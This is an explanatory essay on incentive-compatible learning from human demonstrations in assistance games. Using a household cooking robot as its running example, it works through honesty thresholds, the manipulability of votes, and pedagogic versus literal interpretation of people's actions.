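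Any false ranking reverses at least one of the three pairs, so p is 1/3. The loss on the scaled rewards is also at least 1/3. If the random stage happens 9% of the time, a lie therefore loses at least 0.01 on average, and the condition holds if ε is at most 0.005. One report can then change the probability of any pair by at most about 0.5% of its value.

Candidates' own answers decide what they get only 9% of the time here, far below the 91% in Ida's case. The share can be this low because the scheme also limits how much one report can affect the outcome the rest of the time, which is easiest in a large group. But limiting influence isn't enough by itself. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains that if no report changes the outcome much, honesty is nearly the best strategy, but so is every other report. The occasional random stage gives people a reason to prefer the honest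 report.

The argument also needs some limit on how much people care about the response. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) studies people who lose something when others learn about them. In its example, Alice is making Bob a sandwich and asks whether he prefers rye or wholewheat. Bob wants the bread he likes, but he doesn't want Alice to know which it is. If he cares enough about secrecy, no sandwich is good enough to make him answer honestly. The paper's mechanisms therefore guarantee that honesty is best only for people whose concern for privacy is below a set maximum. M sets the same kind of limit for dinners.

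### Repeated turns at the controls

Fickinger and colleagues published a different version of the result in July 2020, which relies on repeated turns instead of a high β. Suppose the housemates take turns steering the robot by remote control, and everyone eats whatever it makes. After each person has had T turns, the robot chooses one dish itself. A turn is honest if the person steers the robot to a favourite dish.

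Theorem 7 of that version starts from any fraction f below 1. It states that if

T > R* / ((1 − f) × Δ),

then a person who is honest on less than a fraction f of her turns would always do better by being honest on all of them. R* is her best reward and Δ is the gap between it and her next-best reward.

The reasoning is similar to that for a single lunch. A person who is honest on less than a fraction f of her T turns loses more than (1 − f) × T × Δ by steering, and the robot's one dish can make up at most R* of that loss. Complete honesty is therefore better than any such plan when T is above R*/((1 − f) × Δ). For Ida, with f at 90%, this threshold is 10/(0.1 × 3), or about 33, so if she has 34 turns, she does better by being completely honest than by being honest on less than 90% of them.

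This doesn't rule out an occasional lie. Ida loses 3 on each dishonest turn, and all her dishonest turns together can gain her at most 10 from the robot's choice. Whether she has 34 turns or 3,400, she might still benefit from lying on up to three of them if that is enough to change what the robot does.

A corollary avoids this problem with a rule that counts the dish each person chose most often as that person's vote. The robot then makes the dish with the most votes. To change her vote, Ida has to be dishonest on at least half of her turns. If her best reward is below C and her gap in rewards is above ε (unrelated to the ε in the retraining scheme), she loses more than (T/2) × ε by doing this and gains less than C. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that when T is above 2C/ε, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other people do.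 For Ida, seven turns are enough. The rule has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes.

The protection depends on the robot using the whole record. Suppose it counted only each person's last turn, and lasagne was worth 9 to Ida. With one false turn she would lose 1 and could gain 8/3, however many turns there were. Ten lunches before one dinner are therefore equivalent to a β of 10 only if she has to cook the wrong dish at all ten to influence dinner.

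Theorem 7 also needs a condition that Fickinger and colleagues don't state. In their model, a person's total reward includes the dishes made on other people's turns, and people can react to what they have seen. Suppose Tomas always steers the robot to pie after Ida has chosen lasagne, and to curry after she has chosen pie. For each pair of turns, choosing lasagne then gives her 7 + 10, while honestly choosing pie gives her 10 + 0. Extra turns only increase what she gains by lying. Tomas would be acting against his own tastes, unless he was trying to strike a bargain with her, but a dominant strategy has to be best whatever he does. The theorem holds if nobody else's choices depend on Ida's, for example because nobody sees hers until the end, or if each person eats only the dishes from their own turns.

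### Demonstrations with several steps

The December propositions cover demonstrations whose rewards add up over T steps, but M limits the reward for only one step. The robot also acts for T steps, so its response can be worth as much as TM. With whole-number rewards, a person may be able to change that response by making one slightly worse choice and giving up only β in reward. The threshold should therefore be TM instead of M.

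A two-step example shows that β > M isn't enough. Suppose pie is worth 10 to Ida, lasagne 9 and curry 0, and β is 15. She cooks two lunches and the robot cooks two dinners, either both pie or both curry. If Tomas has made curry twice, the robot makes pie only when Ida has cooked one pie and one lasagne. If Tomas has made anything else, it makes pie only when Ida has cooked two pies.

| Tomas's lunches | Ida cooks two pies | Ida cooks one pie and one lasagne |
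|---|---|---|
| Curry twice | 15 × 20 + 0 = 300 | 15 × 19 + 20 = 305 |
| Anything else | 15 × 20 + 20 = 320 | 15 × 19 + 0 = 285 |

In the first row, Ida does better by replacing one pie with lasagne than by being honest. In the second, honesty gives her 320, and no other pair of lunches could give her more than 305 under any rule. Her best lunches therefore depend on what Tomas cooks, so the mechanism isn't straightforward even though β is well above M. If β were above TM, which is 20 here, Ida would lose more from even one lasagne than she could gain from two dinners.

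Averaging the rewards instead of adding them gives the same threshold. The two dinners would then be worth at most 10, but replacing one pie with lasagne would reduce the reward by only β/2.

Fractional rewards also cause a problem because γ is a gap between the rewards for single steps, while a person chooses between whole trajectories. Suppose Ida's shopping budget for two lunches allows pie and then toast, worth 10 and 0, soup on both days, worth 5 and 4.9, or toast on both days, worth nothing. The robot has the same budget for two dinners. The gap between the best single reward and the next best is 10 − 5 = 5, so the threshold in Proposition 3 is 10/5 = 2, and allowing for two steps raises it only to 4. But the totals for pie and toast and for two days of soup are 10 and 9.9, a difference of only 0.1. If the robot makes toast twice when she cooks pie, and pie and toast when she cooks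 soup, then cooking soup gains her 10 from the robot's dinners and loses her 0.1 × β from her own lunches, so honesty is best only if β is above 100.

The corrected threshold is the difference between the best and worst totals the robot could give her, divided by the gap between her best and next-best totals. When every step offers the same options regardless of what came before, the smallest departure from the best trajectory is one slightly worse step, and the threshold is TM/γ. When early choices limit later ones, as they do under the budget, the gap between her best and next-best totals may be much smaller than γ. This is more likely in long demonstrations, which have so many possible trajectories that one may well come very close to the best.

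Chance can also reduce the gap, even if all the rewards are whole numbers. If one way of making pie is 1% more likely to burn it, and a burnt pie is worth 0, the two methods differ by only 0.1 on average. When results are uncertain, the threshold depends on the gap between the expected totals of Ida's plans.

### Two favourites

Unlike a small gap, a tie for first place is a problem that no β can solve. Suppose pie and lasagne are both worth 10 to Ida and curry is worth 0, and the robot follows the majority. If Tomas cooks curry and Ruth cooks lasagne, Ida should cook lasagne, which makes dinner worth 10 instead of 20/3. If Ruth cooks pie instead, Ida should cook pie. Either lunch is worth 10β to Ida, so she loses nothing at lunch by choosing strategically, and her best choice depends on Ruth's however large β is.

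γ doesn't reflect this problem, because it counts only rewards strictly below the best. Both propositions therefore need the extra assumption that everyone has a single best choice. Ties aren't rare on a whole-number scale. If each of three dishes was equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 10, at least two of them would share first place 13% of the time. The July corollary explicitly allows people with tied favourites, so its claim that honesty is a dominant strategy needs the same correction. Theorem 7 doesn't, since it counts a turn spent on either favourite as honest. Nissim and colleagues avoid ties in their retraining example by assuming that each candidate has a strict order of preference among the three programmes.

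When two dishes tie as Ida's favourites, she will still cook one of them if β is above the corrected threshold. The robot can then infer that the dish she cooks is one of her best options, but not that she prefers it to the other favourite.

### How large a fraction is sufficient

Fickinger and colleagues' "sufficient fraction of the rewards" depends on the range of rewards and the smallest gap, γ. For one step and rewards from 0 to M, the share from a person's own work must be above M/(M + γ). When M is 10, this minimum varies with γ as follows.

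| Smallest gap γ | β must be above | Own-work share must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The gap can't be larger than M, so a guarantee that covers every rule always requires a share above 50%, even if everything except the favourite is worthless. The required share can be as close to 100% as you like, because two options can be almost equal in value. It also rises with the number of steps. With whole-number rewards up to 10 and ten steps, β must be above 100, which means a share above 99%.

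Measuring how much of a person's reward came from her own work won't show whether she has passed the threshold. Suppose β is only 0.1, Ida cooks pie, and the robot makes curry. All of her reward comes from lunch, because dinner is worth nothing to her. Yet this outcome gives her the most reason to cook something else next time. The relevant comparison is with the best dinner she could have had by lying, which a record of what she ate doesn't include.

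Near-ties push the threshold towards 100%, but they also limit how much Ida will give up to influence the robot. With one lunch and one dinner, she can never gain by cooking a dish worth less to her than her favourite by more than M/β, because she would lose more at lunch than she could gain at dinner. If M is 10, β is 100 and her favourite is worth 10 to her, whatever she cooks is worth at least 9.9. The robot can rely on that without knowing γ, but it can't tell whether she cooked her favourite or a dish she likes almost as much.

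## What happens below the threshold: a worked vote and a simulation

If people's two best options can be almost equally good, no finite β guarantees that everyone is honest, but a finite β may still be enough for most people. In their Proposition 4, Fickinger and colleagues work out how many people it is enough for under one rule, the housemates' vote on dinner. The vote has three people and three options, and ties are broken at random. Each person's values for the options are zero or more and add up to 1.

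They find that a third of all possible reward functions are manipulable when β is 0 and a ninth when β is 1. They say only that the proof uses a geometric argument, but that argument can be reconstructed, and it also gives the fraction for every other β.

### When a false vote pays

A person values the three options at a, b and c, from best to worst. If the other two people choose the same option, it wins whatever she does. If one of them chooses her favourite, she can make it win by choosing it too. She can gain by lying only if one of them chooses her second option and the other her third.

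An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth (a + b + c)/3, or 1/3. A vote for her second option makes it win, which is worth b. Once her own lunch is included, honesty gives her βa + 1/3 and the false vote gives her βb + b, so lying pays when

(1 + β)b > βa + 1/3.

Choosing her third option never pays, because it makes both her lunch and her dinner worse.

When β is 0, the condition is just b > 1/3, meaning she likes her second option better than the average of the three. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014) prove more generally that if every voter has a different favourite, an honest tie is stable exactly when nobody values another voter's favourite above the average of the tied options.

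For someone whose second option is better than average, honesty is best once β reaches

(b − 1/3)/(a − b).

The numerator is what she gains at dinner by lying, and the denominator is what she loses at lunch, before weighting by β. Ida's values add up to 17 instead of 1, so their average is 17/3 and the formula gives (7 − 17/3)/3 = 4/9, as before.

The table compares this threshold with the general bound M/γ for three people. M is 1, the most an option can be worth, and γ is the gap in value between each person's top two options.

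| Values | Honesty is best in this vote from β = | Own-work share | General bound on β | Own-work share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.67 | 40% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 5.3 | 84% | 50 | 98% |

The first person would rather risk the tie than settle for her second option, so she is honest even when her own lunch counts for nothing. The other two would gain about 0.07 and 0.11 by lying, but what they would lose at lunch differs much more, at 0.1β for the second person and only 0.02β for the third. The third therefore needs a β eight times as high to be honest, even though their tastes look much alike.

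### How many people could gain by lying

We can find the fraction of reward functions that are manipulable by treating each one as a point in a triangle. At each corner, one option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The six possible rankings of the options divide the triangle into six smaller triangles of equal size, so we only need to look at one ranking. The corners of its smaller triangle are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

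The border between honest and manipulable people is the line (1 + β)b = βa + 1/3. It always passes through the corner where all three options are worth 1/3. On the opposite side of the small triangle, c is 0 and b runs from 0 to 1/2. The line crosses that side at

b = (1 + 3β)/(3(1 + 2β)),

and everyone beyond that point is manipulable. Because the line starts at the opposite corner, it divides the triangle's area in the same proportion as it divides the side. The manipulable fraction is therefore 1 − 2b, or

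1/(3(1 + 2β)).

This general formula isn't in either 2020 paper, but it reproduces the two values in Proposition 4. The last column of the table below uses it to give the chance that, when all three people have different favourites and vote honestly, at least one of them would have done better by lying. This assumes that their tastes are independent and every reward function is equally likely.

| β | Own-work share | Manipulable reward functions | Honest three-way ties in which someone could gain by lying |
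|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 28% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 11% | 30% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.6% (1/63) | 4.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.17% | 0.5% |

In Theorem 8 of the July version, Fickinger and colleagues state that 1/9 of reward functions are manipulable when people announce a vote but not when they demonstrate it. That fraction should equal the drop from β = 0 to β = 1, but the drop is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 by both this calculation and the December paper's numbers. They may have given the fraction that remains manipulable instead of the fraction that stops being manipulable.

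The fraction of people who can gain by lying never reaches zero, but the gap between those people's top two options shrinks as β grows. The gap is largest near the point where the border meets the side of the triangle, where it approaches 1 − 2b, the same expression as the fraction. When β is 10, anyone who could gain by lying has a favourite and a second option within 1/63 (about 0.016) of each other. If the robot assumes that she chose her favourite, it is either right or wrong by less than that. The limit that holds for every rule, M/β, allows an error of up to 0.1.

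### What the fraction depends on

Proposition 4 counts reward functions rather than people, so its formula describes a real group only if the members' tastes are spread evenly over the triangle. There is no reason to expect such an even spread, for lunches or for anything else. If everyone in a group had values of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, all of them would be manipulable until β reached 5.3. If everyone had one clear favourite and two poor alternatives, nobody would be manipulable at any β.

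The number of voters matters too. Suppose there are five people, and the other four split evenly between a person's second and third options. Her favourite can't win, and if she votes for it, the other two options tie, which is worth (b + c)/2 to her. Voting for her second option gets her b. So when β is 0, everyone who prefers their second option to their third is manipulable, which is almost everyone instead of a third of people. By the same geometry, the manipulable fraction with five voters is 1/(1 + 4β), or 20% when β is 1 and 2.4% when β is 10.

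A manipulable person is someone who could gain by lying in some situation, and that situation is rarer with five voters than with three, so people in the larger vote don't necessarily lie three times as often. If the others are equally likely to choose each option, two of them split between her second and third options 22% of the time, while four of them split evenly between those options 7.4% of the time. When β is 0, the rarer situation exactly offsets the larger share of manipulable people, and a randomly drawn person would gain by lying 7.4% of the time in either vote. When β is 1, she would gain 2.5% of the time with three voters and 1.5% with five.

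### What the robot sees when several people could gain

It is difficult for a designer to correct for lies by working out who has a reason to tell them, as the kitchen example shows. Lasagne is the second choice of both Ida and Tomas, and pie is Ruth's second choice. All three have the same threshold of 4/9, and when β is below it, each would rather compromise than accept a three-way tie.

In each of the three stable outcomes, exactly one person lies by cooking a dish that isn't their favourite: Ida cooks lasagne, Tomas cooks lasagne, or Ruth cooks pie. Once one of them has compromised, the other two do best to cook their favourites. If the robot sees Ida and Ruth cook lasagne and Tomas cook curry, it can't tell whether Ida is compromising or lasagne is her favourite.

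They may also fail to coordinate. If Ida cooks lasagne hoping for a compromise while Ruth cooks pie for the same reason, the vote is still tied. Each has eaten the other's favourite lunch and gained nothing, and the robot wrongly infers that Ida prefers lasagne and Ruth prefers pie.

When β is 0, all three could cook curry every day, and neither Ida nor Ruth could improve dinner by changing her own lunch, although they can't stand curry. Elkind and colleagues point out that with three or more voters, any option can win a stable vote this way. When they add a tiny bonus for voting honestly, an option that everyone ranks last can no longer win. Even a very small positive β has a similar effect, because someone who can't change dinner may as well have the lunch she likes. It can't stop Ida's compromise, though, because that lie does change dinner.

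It isn't obvious that the designer should want to stop people from lying. When all three vote honestly and tie, their rewards total 1 on average. Suppose β is 0, all reward functions are equally likely, and one person who can gain by lying does so. Her second choice then wins, which on average gives her 0.39, the person whose favourite it is 0.61, and the third person 0.19, for a total of about 1.19. Raising β would give the robot better information about what people like but, under this rule, would make dinner worse on average. A lie can still hurt the group in a particular case, for example if the third person gets nothing from the winning dish and the other two don't care much for it either.

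### Two people on a grid

Both 2020 papers also simulate a robot that learns from whole trajectories by matching their average feature counts. Here lying reduced the total.

In the July simulation, Fickinger and colleagues used a five-by-six grid with three features. Two simulated people each gave the robot one path of 40 steps, and the robot then followed the best path under the weights it had inferred. The second person's weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. A solver looked for her best path, given the first person's path.

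The simulation used two versions of the first person. When the first person cared only about the first feature (weights 1, 0, 0), the second person did best by being honest. When the first person cared only about the third feature (weights 0, 0, 1), the solver found a path for the second person that differed from her honest one.

The weights may explain this. The first feature is worth 0.9 to the second person, nearly as much as her favourite, so she loses little if the robot collects it instead. The third feature is worth nothing to her, so any step the robot spends on it is wasted from her point of view. If the first person collects it 30 times and she wants the robot to collect none, she would have to collect it −30 times to cancel his influence, which is impossible.

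The closest she can get is to collect none of the third feature. On an honest path she could cross squares that contain it, since they do her no harm. But if she is acting strategically, she has a reason to go around them, even if the detour earns her less, because each crossing raises the average the robot will match. The robot then infers weights from a pool that exaggerates how little she wants the third feature.

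In the December version, Fickinger and colleagues varied β while the first person stayed honest. They report that once β was above 100, the second person had an incentive to be honest and the total reward from the robot's path rose significantly.

β weighs different things in the vote and in the solver, so this can't be read as an own-work share of 99% and compared with the shares for the vote. In the vote, β weighs reward from lunch against reward from dinner, while in the solver it weighs the reward from the demonstration against a squared distance between feature counts, which stands in for the reward from the robot. Suppose a path is 30 away from the target on one feature, and a detour that lowers the reward by 10 would bring it to within 20. The squared distance falls from 900 to 400, so the detour is worth taking unless β is above 50. If the path were twice as long and all these numbers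 doubled, the detour would lower the reward by 20 and the squared distance from 3,600 to 1,600, so the threshold would rise to 100 although nobody's tastes had changed. The solver also discounts the rewards from later steps of the demonstration, but not their effect on the distance.

The July paper uses the simulation to show that the method isn't straightforward, which takes only one profitable lie on one small grid. Because the solver finds only an approximate best response, this evidence is slightly weaker than a proof, and a profitable lie may exist even where the solver selects honesty.

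The simulation can't show how common such lies are or how high β usually needs to be. Both could change with the layout of the grid, the number of steps and the two people's tastes, as the July pairings show. The December result also depends on the first person being honest at every β. If he also adjusted his path to hers, both might exaggerate, as Ida and Tomas did with the chilli.

A computed best response also predicts people's behaviour poorly. In *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018) analysed votes by 595 people in an earlier experiment. Each person played up to 20 rounds with three candidates and saw a rough poll before voting. They earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents for their second option and nothing for their third. They earned nothing for the vote itself, so β was 0.

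About 10–15% of the voters always voted honestly. Around 40% often switched to their second option when their favourite was last in the poll, which could be profitable, and otherwise voted honestly. The remaining half or so also tended to vote for their second option when it was leading the poll, even if their favourite wasn't last and they had nothing to gain by switching. A β high enough to make every false vote unprofitable might not make this last group honest, because many of their false votes were already unprofitable.

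## One person and a helper with the same goal: choosing in order to teach

Suppose Tomas and Ruth move out, and the robot cooks only for Ida. She has no reason to mislead it, because a robot with a false idea of her tastes would cook her worse dinners. But she may still have a reason not to cook her favourite. If she makes pie every day, the robot never learns what to cook when the shop has run out of pastry. One lunch of lasagne, which is worth 3 less to her than pie, could teach it that she likes lasagne much better than curry. However, a robot that assumed she always cooks her favourite would conclude that she prefers lasagne to pie.

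In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the assistance game with one principal. They proved that the choice an expert would make alone isn't always her best choice when a robot is learning from her.

### When the expert's choice is a poor lesson

In one example, a person makes two office items and a robot then makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

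Working alone, she would make two staples if θ was below 0.5 and two paperclips if it was above. She might make one of each only if θ was exactly 0.5, where all three choices are equally good. A robot that expects this and sees two staples can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. Its best plan is to act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples.

That is a poor result for someone whose θ is 0.49:

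| She makes | Worth of her items | The robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is false but much closer to the truth than 0.25. By the same calculation, she does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot learns that she does this, its best responses stay the same, so neither has a reason to change.

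Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the value of the robot's items just slightly, from 67.5 to 67.8, because only about 11% of tastes fall in the range and nobody in it gains more than 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a grid. The person steered for the first half of each run, then the robot started from a random square and used what it had learned. The rewards depended on how near the robot was to each of three known points in some runs and ten in others, and only the person knew how much each point was worth. The robot inferred these values by matching average feature counts, the method that Ida and Tomas exploited with the chilli. On one map with two good areas, an expert working alone went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A path chosen to teach the robot visited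 both areas.

To find a teaching path, they chose the trajectory that maximised

reward of the path − η × (squared distance between its feature counts and the target counts).

The target is the counts the robot would expect from someone with her true weights, and η sets how much teaching matters. Fickinger and colleagues' solver makes the same trade-off, with β in place of 1/η. The solver finds misleading paths because its target cancels out another person's demonstration.

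Across 500 random sets of weights, the robot lost less reward after a teaching path than after an expert's path, and the rewards it inferred were closer to the true ones. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (F above 962, p below .0001). This shows that teaching can help, but the people were simulated and their teaching suited this particular robot, so it doesn't show whether real people teach this way.

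### Reading a choice as work or as a lesson

A *literal* robot interprets a person's action as if she were working alone. A *pragmatic* robot interprets it as if she chose it partly to inform the robot. A person who does choose her actions partly for that reason is *pedagogic*.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that differ only in how they interpret a person's actions. The person wants soup, but both robots start out expecting her to want salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew which dish she wanted, so it doesn't take the wait as a hint and still expects salad. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to expecting soup.

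In simulations with four recipes and a person whose choices were slightly random, the pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time when the person was pedagogic and the robot was pragmatic. They succeeded 46% of the time when the person worked as if alone and the robot was literal. With a person who never made mistakes, the rates were 100% and 71%.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that the person sometimes takes a worse action because it is a better signal. But she can sometimes teach without giving up any reward. In their cooking example, a sandwich and a soup both need bread and meat, and only the soup needs tomatoes. Someone who wants soup has to add all three anyway, so she can show the helper what she wants by adding the tomatoes first.

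Signals also need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a blue button and a red button who wants the robot to fetch either a blue or a red object. The person could press blue for the blue object, which seems natural, or blue for the red one, which works just as well if the person and the robot both expect it. Similarly, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstration from one person to another conveys more than the ordinary action only if the observer understands that the actor means to communicate.

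### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct even if the person never makes a mistake. They call a robot "corrigible" if the person can always steer it to her goal.

In the task, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. The low shape needs both of these blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side. Each correct block earns a reward of 1, and each wrong block loses 1.

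Someone who wants the low shape has one best move, which is to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can put hers in either place and leave the other to the robot. The literal robot therefore expects a side move with probability 1 from the first person and 1/2 from the second. If b is its starting belief that she wants the low shape, then after a side move Bayes' rule gives

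b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

When b is 0.25, the robot's belief in the low shape rises only to 0.40. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. She can't correct it by putting her own block on top, because that fits only the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing she does can get her the low shape. Being more careful doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that she always makes a best move.

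The limit arises because two goals can share best moves. If her goal has k best moves and the rival goal has those same moves among its m best moves, the robot's belief in her goal rises from b to mb/(mb + k(1 − b)), so the robot learns nothing when k and m are equal.

Lazarski and Fisac get past the limit by having each player reason about the other:

| Level | Player | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
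| 0 | Person | She is working alone |
| 1 | Robot | The person is at level 0 |
| 2 | Person | The robot is at level 1 and sometimes makes mistakes |
| 3 | Robot | The person is at level 2 |

The mistakes are what break the tie. Suppose b is 0.25 and the level-1 robot errs as often as in most of Lazarski and Fisac's calculations. After a side move, it puts the last block at the side 40% of the time. After a top move, it is certain that she wants the tall shape, but it still puts the last block on top 12% of the time. The level-2 person can then expect these average rewards:

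| She wants | Side move | Top move |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

The two moves were equally good for the tall shape when she ignored the robot, but now the top move is better because it leaves the robot less doubt about which shape she wants. The level-3 robot expects everyone who wants the tall shape to start at the top, so a side move raises its belief in the low shape from 0.25 to 1. The robot then puts the last block at the side, which completes the low shape. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by signalling her goal, because the top move was already one of her two best.

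This result is sensitive to assumptions about mistakes. If the level-1 robot puts the last block at the side only 1.8% of the time after a side move, the advantage of the better move falls to about 0.04 for both goals, and the person must be precise enough to act on it. If that robot never errs, the advantage disappears when b is below 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac show that the precision the person needs grows exponentially as the robot's mistakes become rarer.

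They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best possible pair of strategies in what they call *action-separable* games. In these games, the reasoning gives each goal moves that signal only that goal, and the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. There must be at least as many moves as goals, so a choice between side and top can't distinguish three shapes.

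Their validation had no human participants. They calculated both robots' beliefs in the block task for many starting beliefs and levels of human error. As the person made fewer errors, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief approached 1, even from a starting belief of 0.01.

### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic robot can be badly wrong about someone who isn't trying to tell it anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that sees someone walk on the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a pedagogic person would walk on the grass to show this, while a literal person might take either route. If both robots start out 50% sure that the grass is off limits, the literal robot becomes 67% sure, by the same formula as for the blocks. The pragmatic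 robot becomes certain, although the person may have just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse of the two possible misreadings whenever the person and the robot share a reward. The expected rewards rank as follows:

teaching person, pragmatic robot ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pragmatic robot.

The first inequality holds because a pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The middle one holds because teaching a literal robot does at least as well as ignoring it. The last holds because a literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal person.

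The ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, because that also depends on how many people teach. In the block task with b at 0.25, the average rewards are:

| | Person signals | Person doesn't signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people signal. If b were 0.1, more than 78% would have to signal.

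People act differently when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, paid participants to move around a grid on which a goal was worth 10 points, white tiles were safe, and each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points. Half of them earned points only for their own moves. The rest also earned the points of a learner who would watch them and then use a different grid, so their β was 1. This second group visited more kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped between safe colours. These detours took time but lost no points, so the participants were signalling through how they broke ties between routes that earned them the same points.

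Milli and Dragan used this experiment to test both kinds of robot. The literal robot did slightly better even with the participants who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The standard model of teaching fit better than the literal model for only 70% of those participants. In a simulation with that mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so the mix can't explain the whole result, and the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

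A model that predicts people's choices better wouldn't necessarily solve this. Suppose, adapting an example from Milli and Dragan, that three people like pie best, and two of them cook pie while one cooks soup. Six like curry best, and four of them cook curry while two cook soup. An accurate model has a third of each group cooking soup, so if the robot starts out assuming that pie and curry are equally likely to be someone's favorite, it learns nothing from seeing that person cook soup. If its model wrongly had two-thirds of the curry lovers cooking soup, the robot would guess that a soup cook prefers curry, which is right for two of the three soup cooks. The error helps because it compensates for the robot ignoring that more people prefer curry.

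Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block task supports this to some extent. When b is below 1/3, nobody can get the low shape from the literal robot, but anyone who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either shape. The argument is weaker for people who interact with a robot only once or don't know that it is looking for signals. Lazarski and Fisac also haven't tested how quickly people learn the convention.

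It would help if the robot could learn which kind of person it was helping. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language with three models released in 2025. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when it was the same as in the previous structure. The other, Lisa, also left out details that had changed, so assuming they were the same gave the wrong structure for 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

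A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Once a model had learned how the speakers differed, it should have asked Lisa about every incomplete instruction and Pia about none. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked them almost equally often, averaging 12 questions to Lisa and 11.75 to Pia. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.5 and 8.5 respectively, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. But in a version without questions, GPT and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence with Lisa, so a model can detect that a partner is literal and still not adjust its questions.

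### What a high own-work weight does to teaching

A high β should suppress costly teaching as well as deception. This is an inference from combining the models, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues weight the person's items and the robot's equally. The threshold argument applies whatever a person's reason for departing from the choice that gives her the most reward from her own action. Above the corrected threshold, she makes that choice whether she would otherwise have taught or deceived.

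In the office example, if we weight the person's own items by β, she makes one of each when θ lies between (β + 40)/(2β + 90) and (β + 50)/(2β + 90). The table shows how this range shrinks as β grows.

| β | Own-work share | Range of θ in which she teaches | Share of all tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.444 to 0.556 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.446 to 0.554 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.455 to 0.545 | 9.1% |
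| 100 | 99% | 0.483 to 0.517 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.498 to 0.502 | 0.5% |

Someone whose θ is 0.49 stops teaching when β passes 205, because she would then give up more (0.02β) than the 4.1 she would gain. No finite β stops everyone from teaching, because the reward given up shrinks toward zero as θ approaches 0.5. When a high β does stop the teaching, the robot can be surer that the person made what she likes best, but it learns less about how much she prefers it to the alternatives. At θ = 0.49, for example, she makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, when 50 of each would have been better for her.

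However high β is, a single principal can teach the robot through her choice between equally good actions without losing any reward. Someone who wants the tall shape, for example, loses nothing by starting at the top, and a loss of zero multiplied by β is still zero. Such ties also leave a gap in the threshold proof when there are several principals. If β is high, a robot that sees someone walk on the pavement can safely infer that the pavement is one of her best routes, but it still needs to know whether she was trying to teach it before it concludes that she was avoiding the grass.

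## What an honest choice still leaves hidden

If β is above the corrected threshold and nobody has tied favourites, the robot can infer each person's favourite option from their actions. But its task is to choose the option with the highest total reward across everyone, which may be one that nobody has a reason to choose for themselves.

### A compromise nobody cooks

The two cooks based on the footnote by Fickinger and colleagues have this problem. We can call them Omar and Lena.

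| | Curry | Lasagne | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
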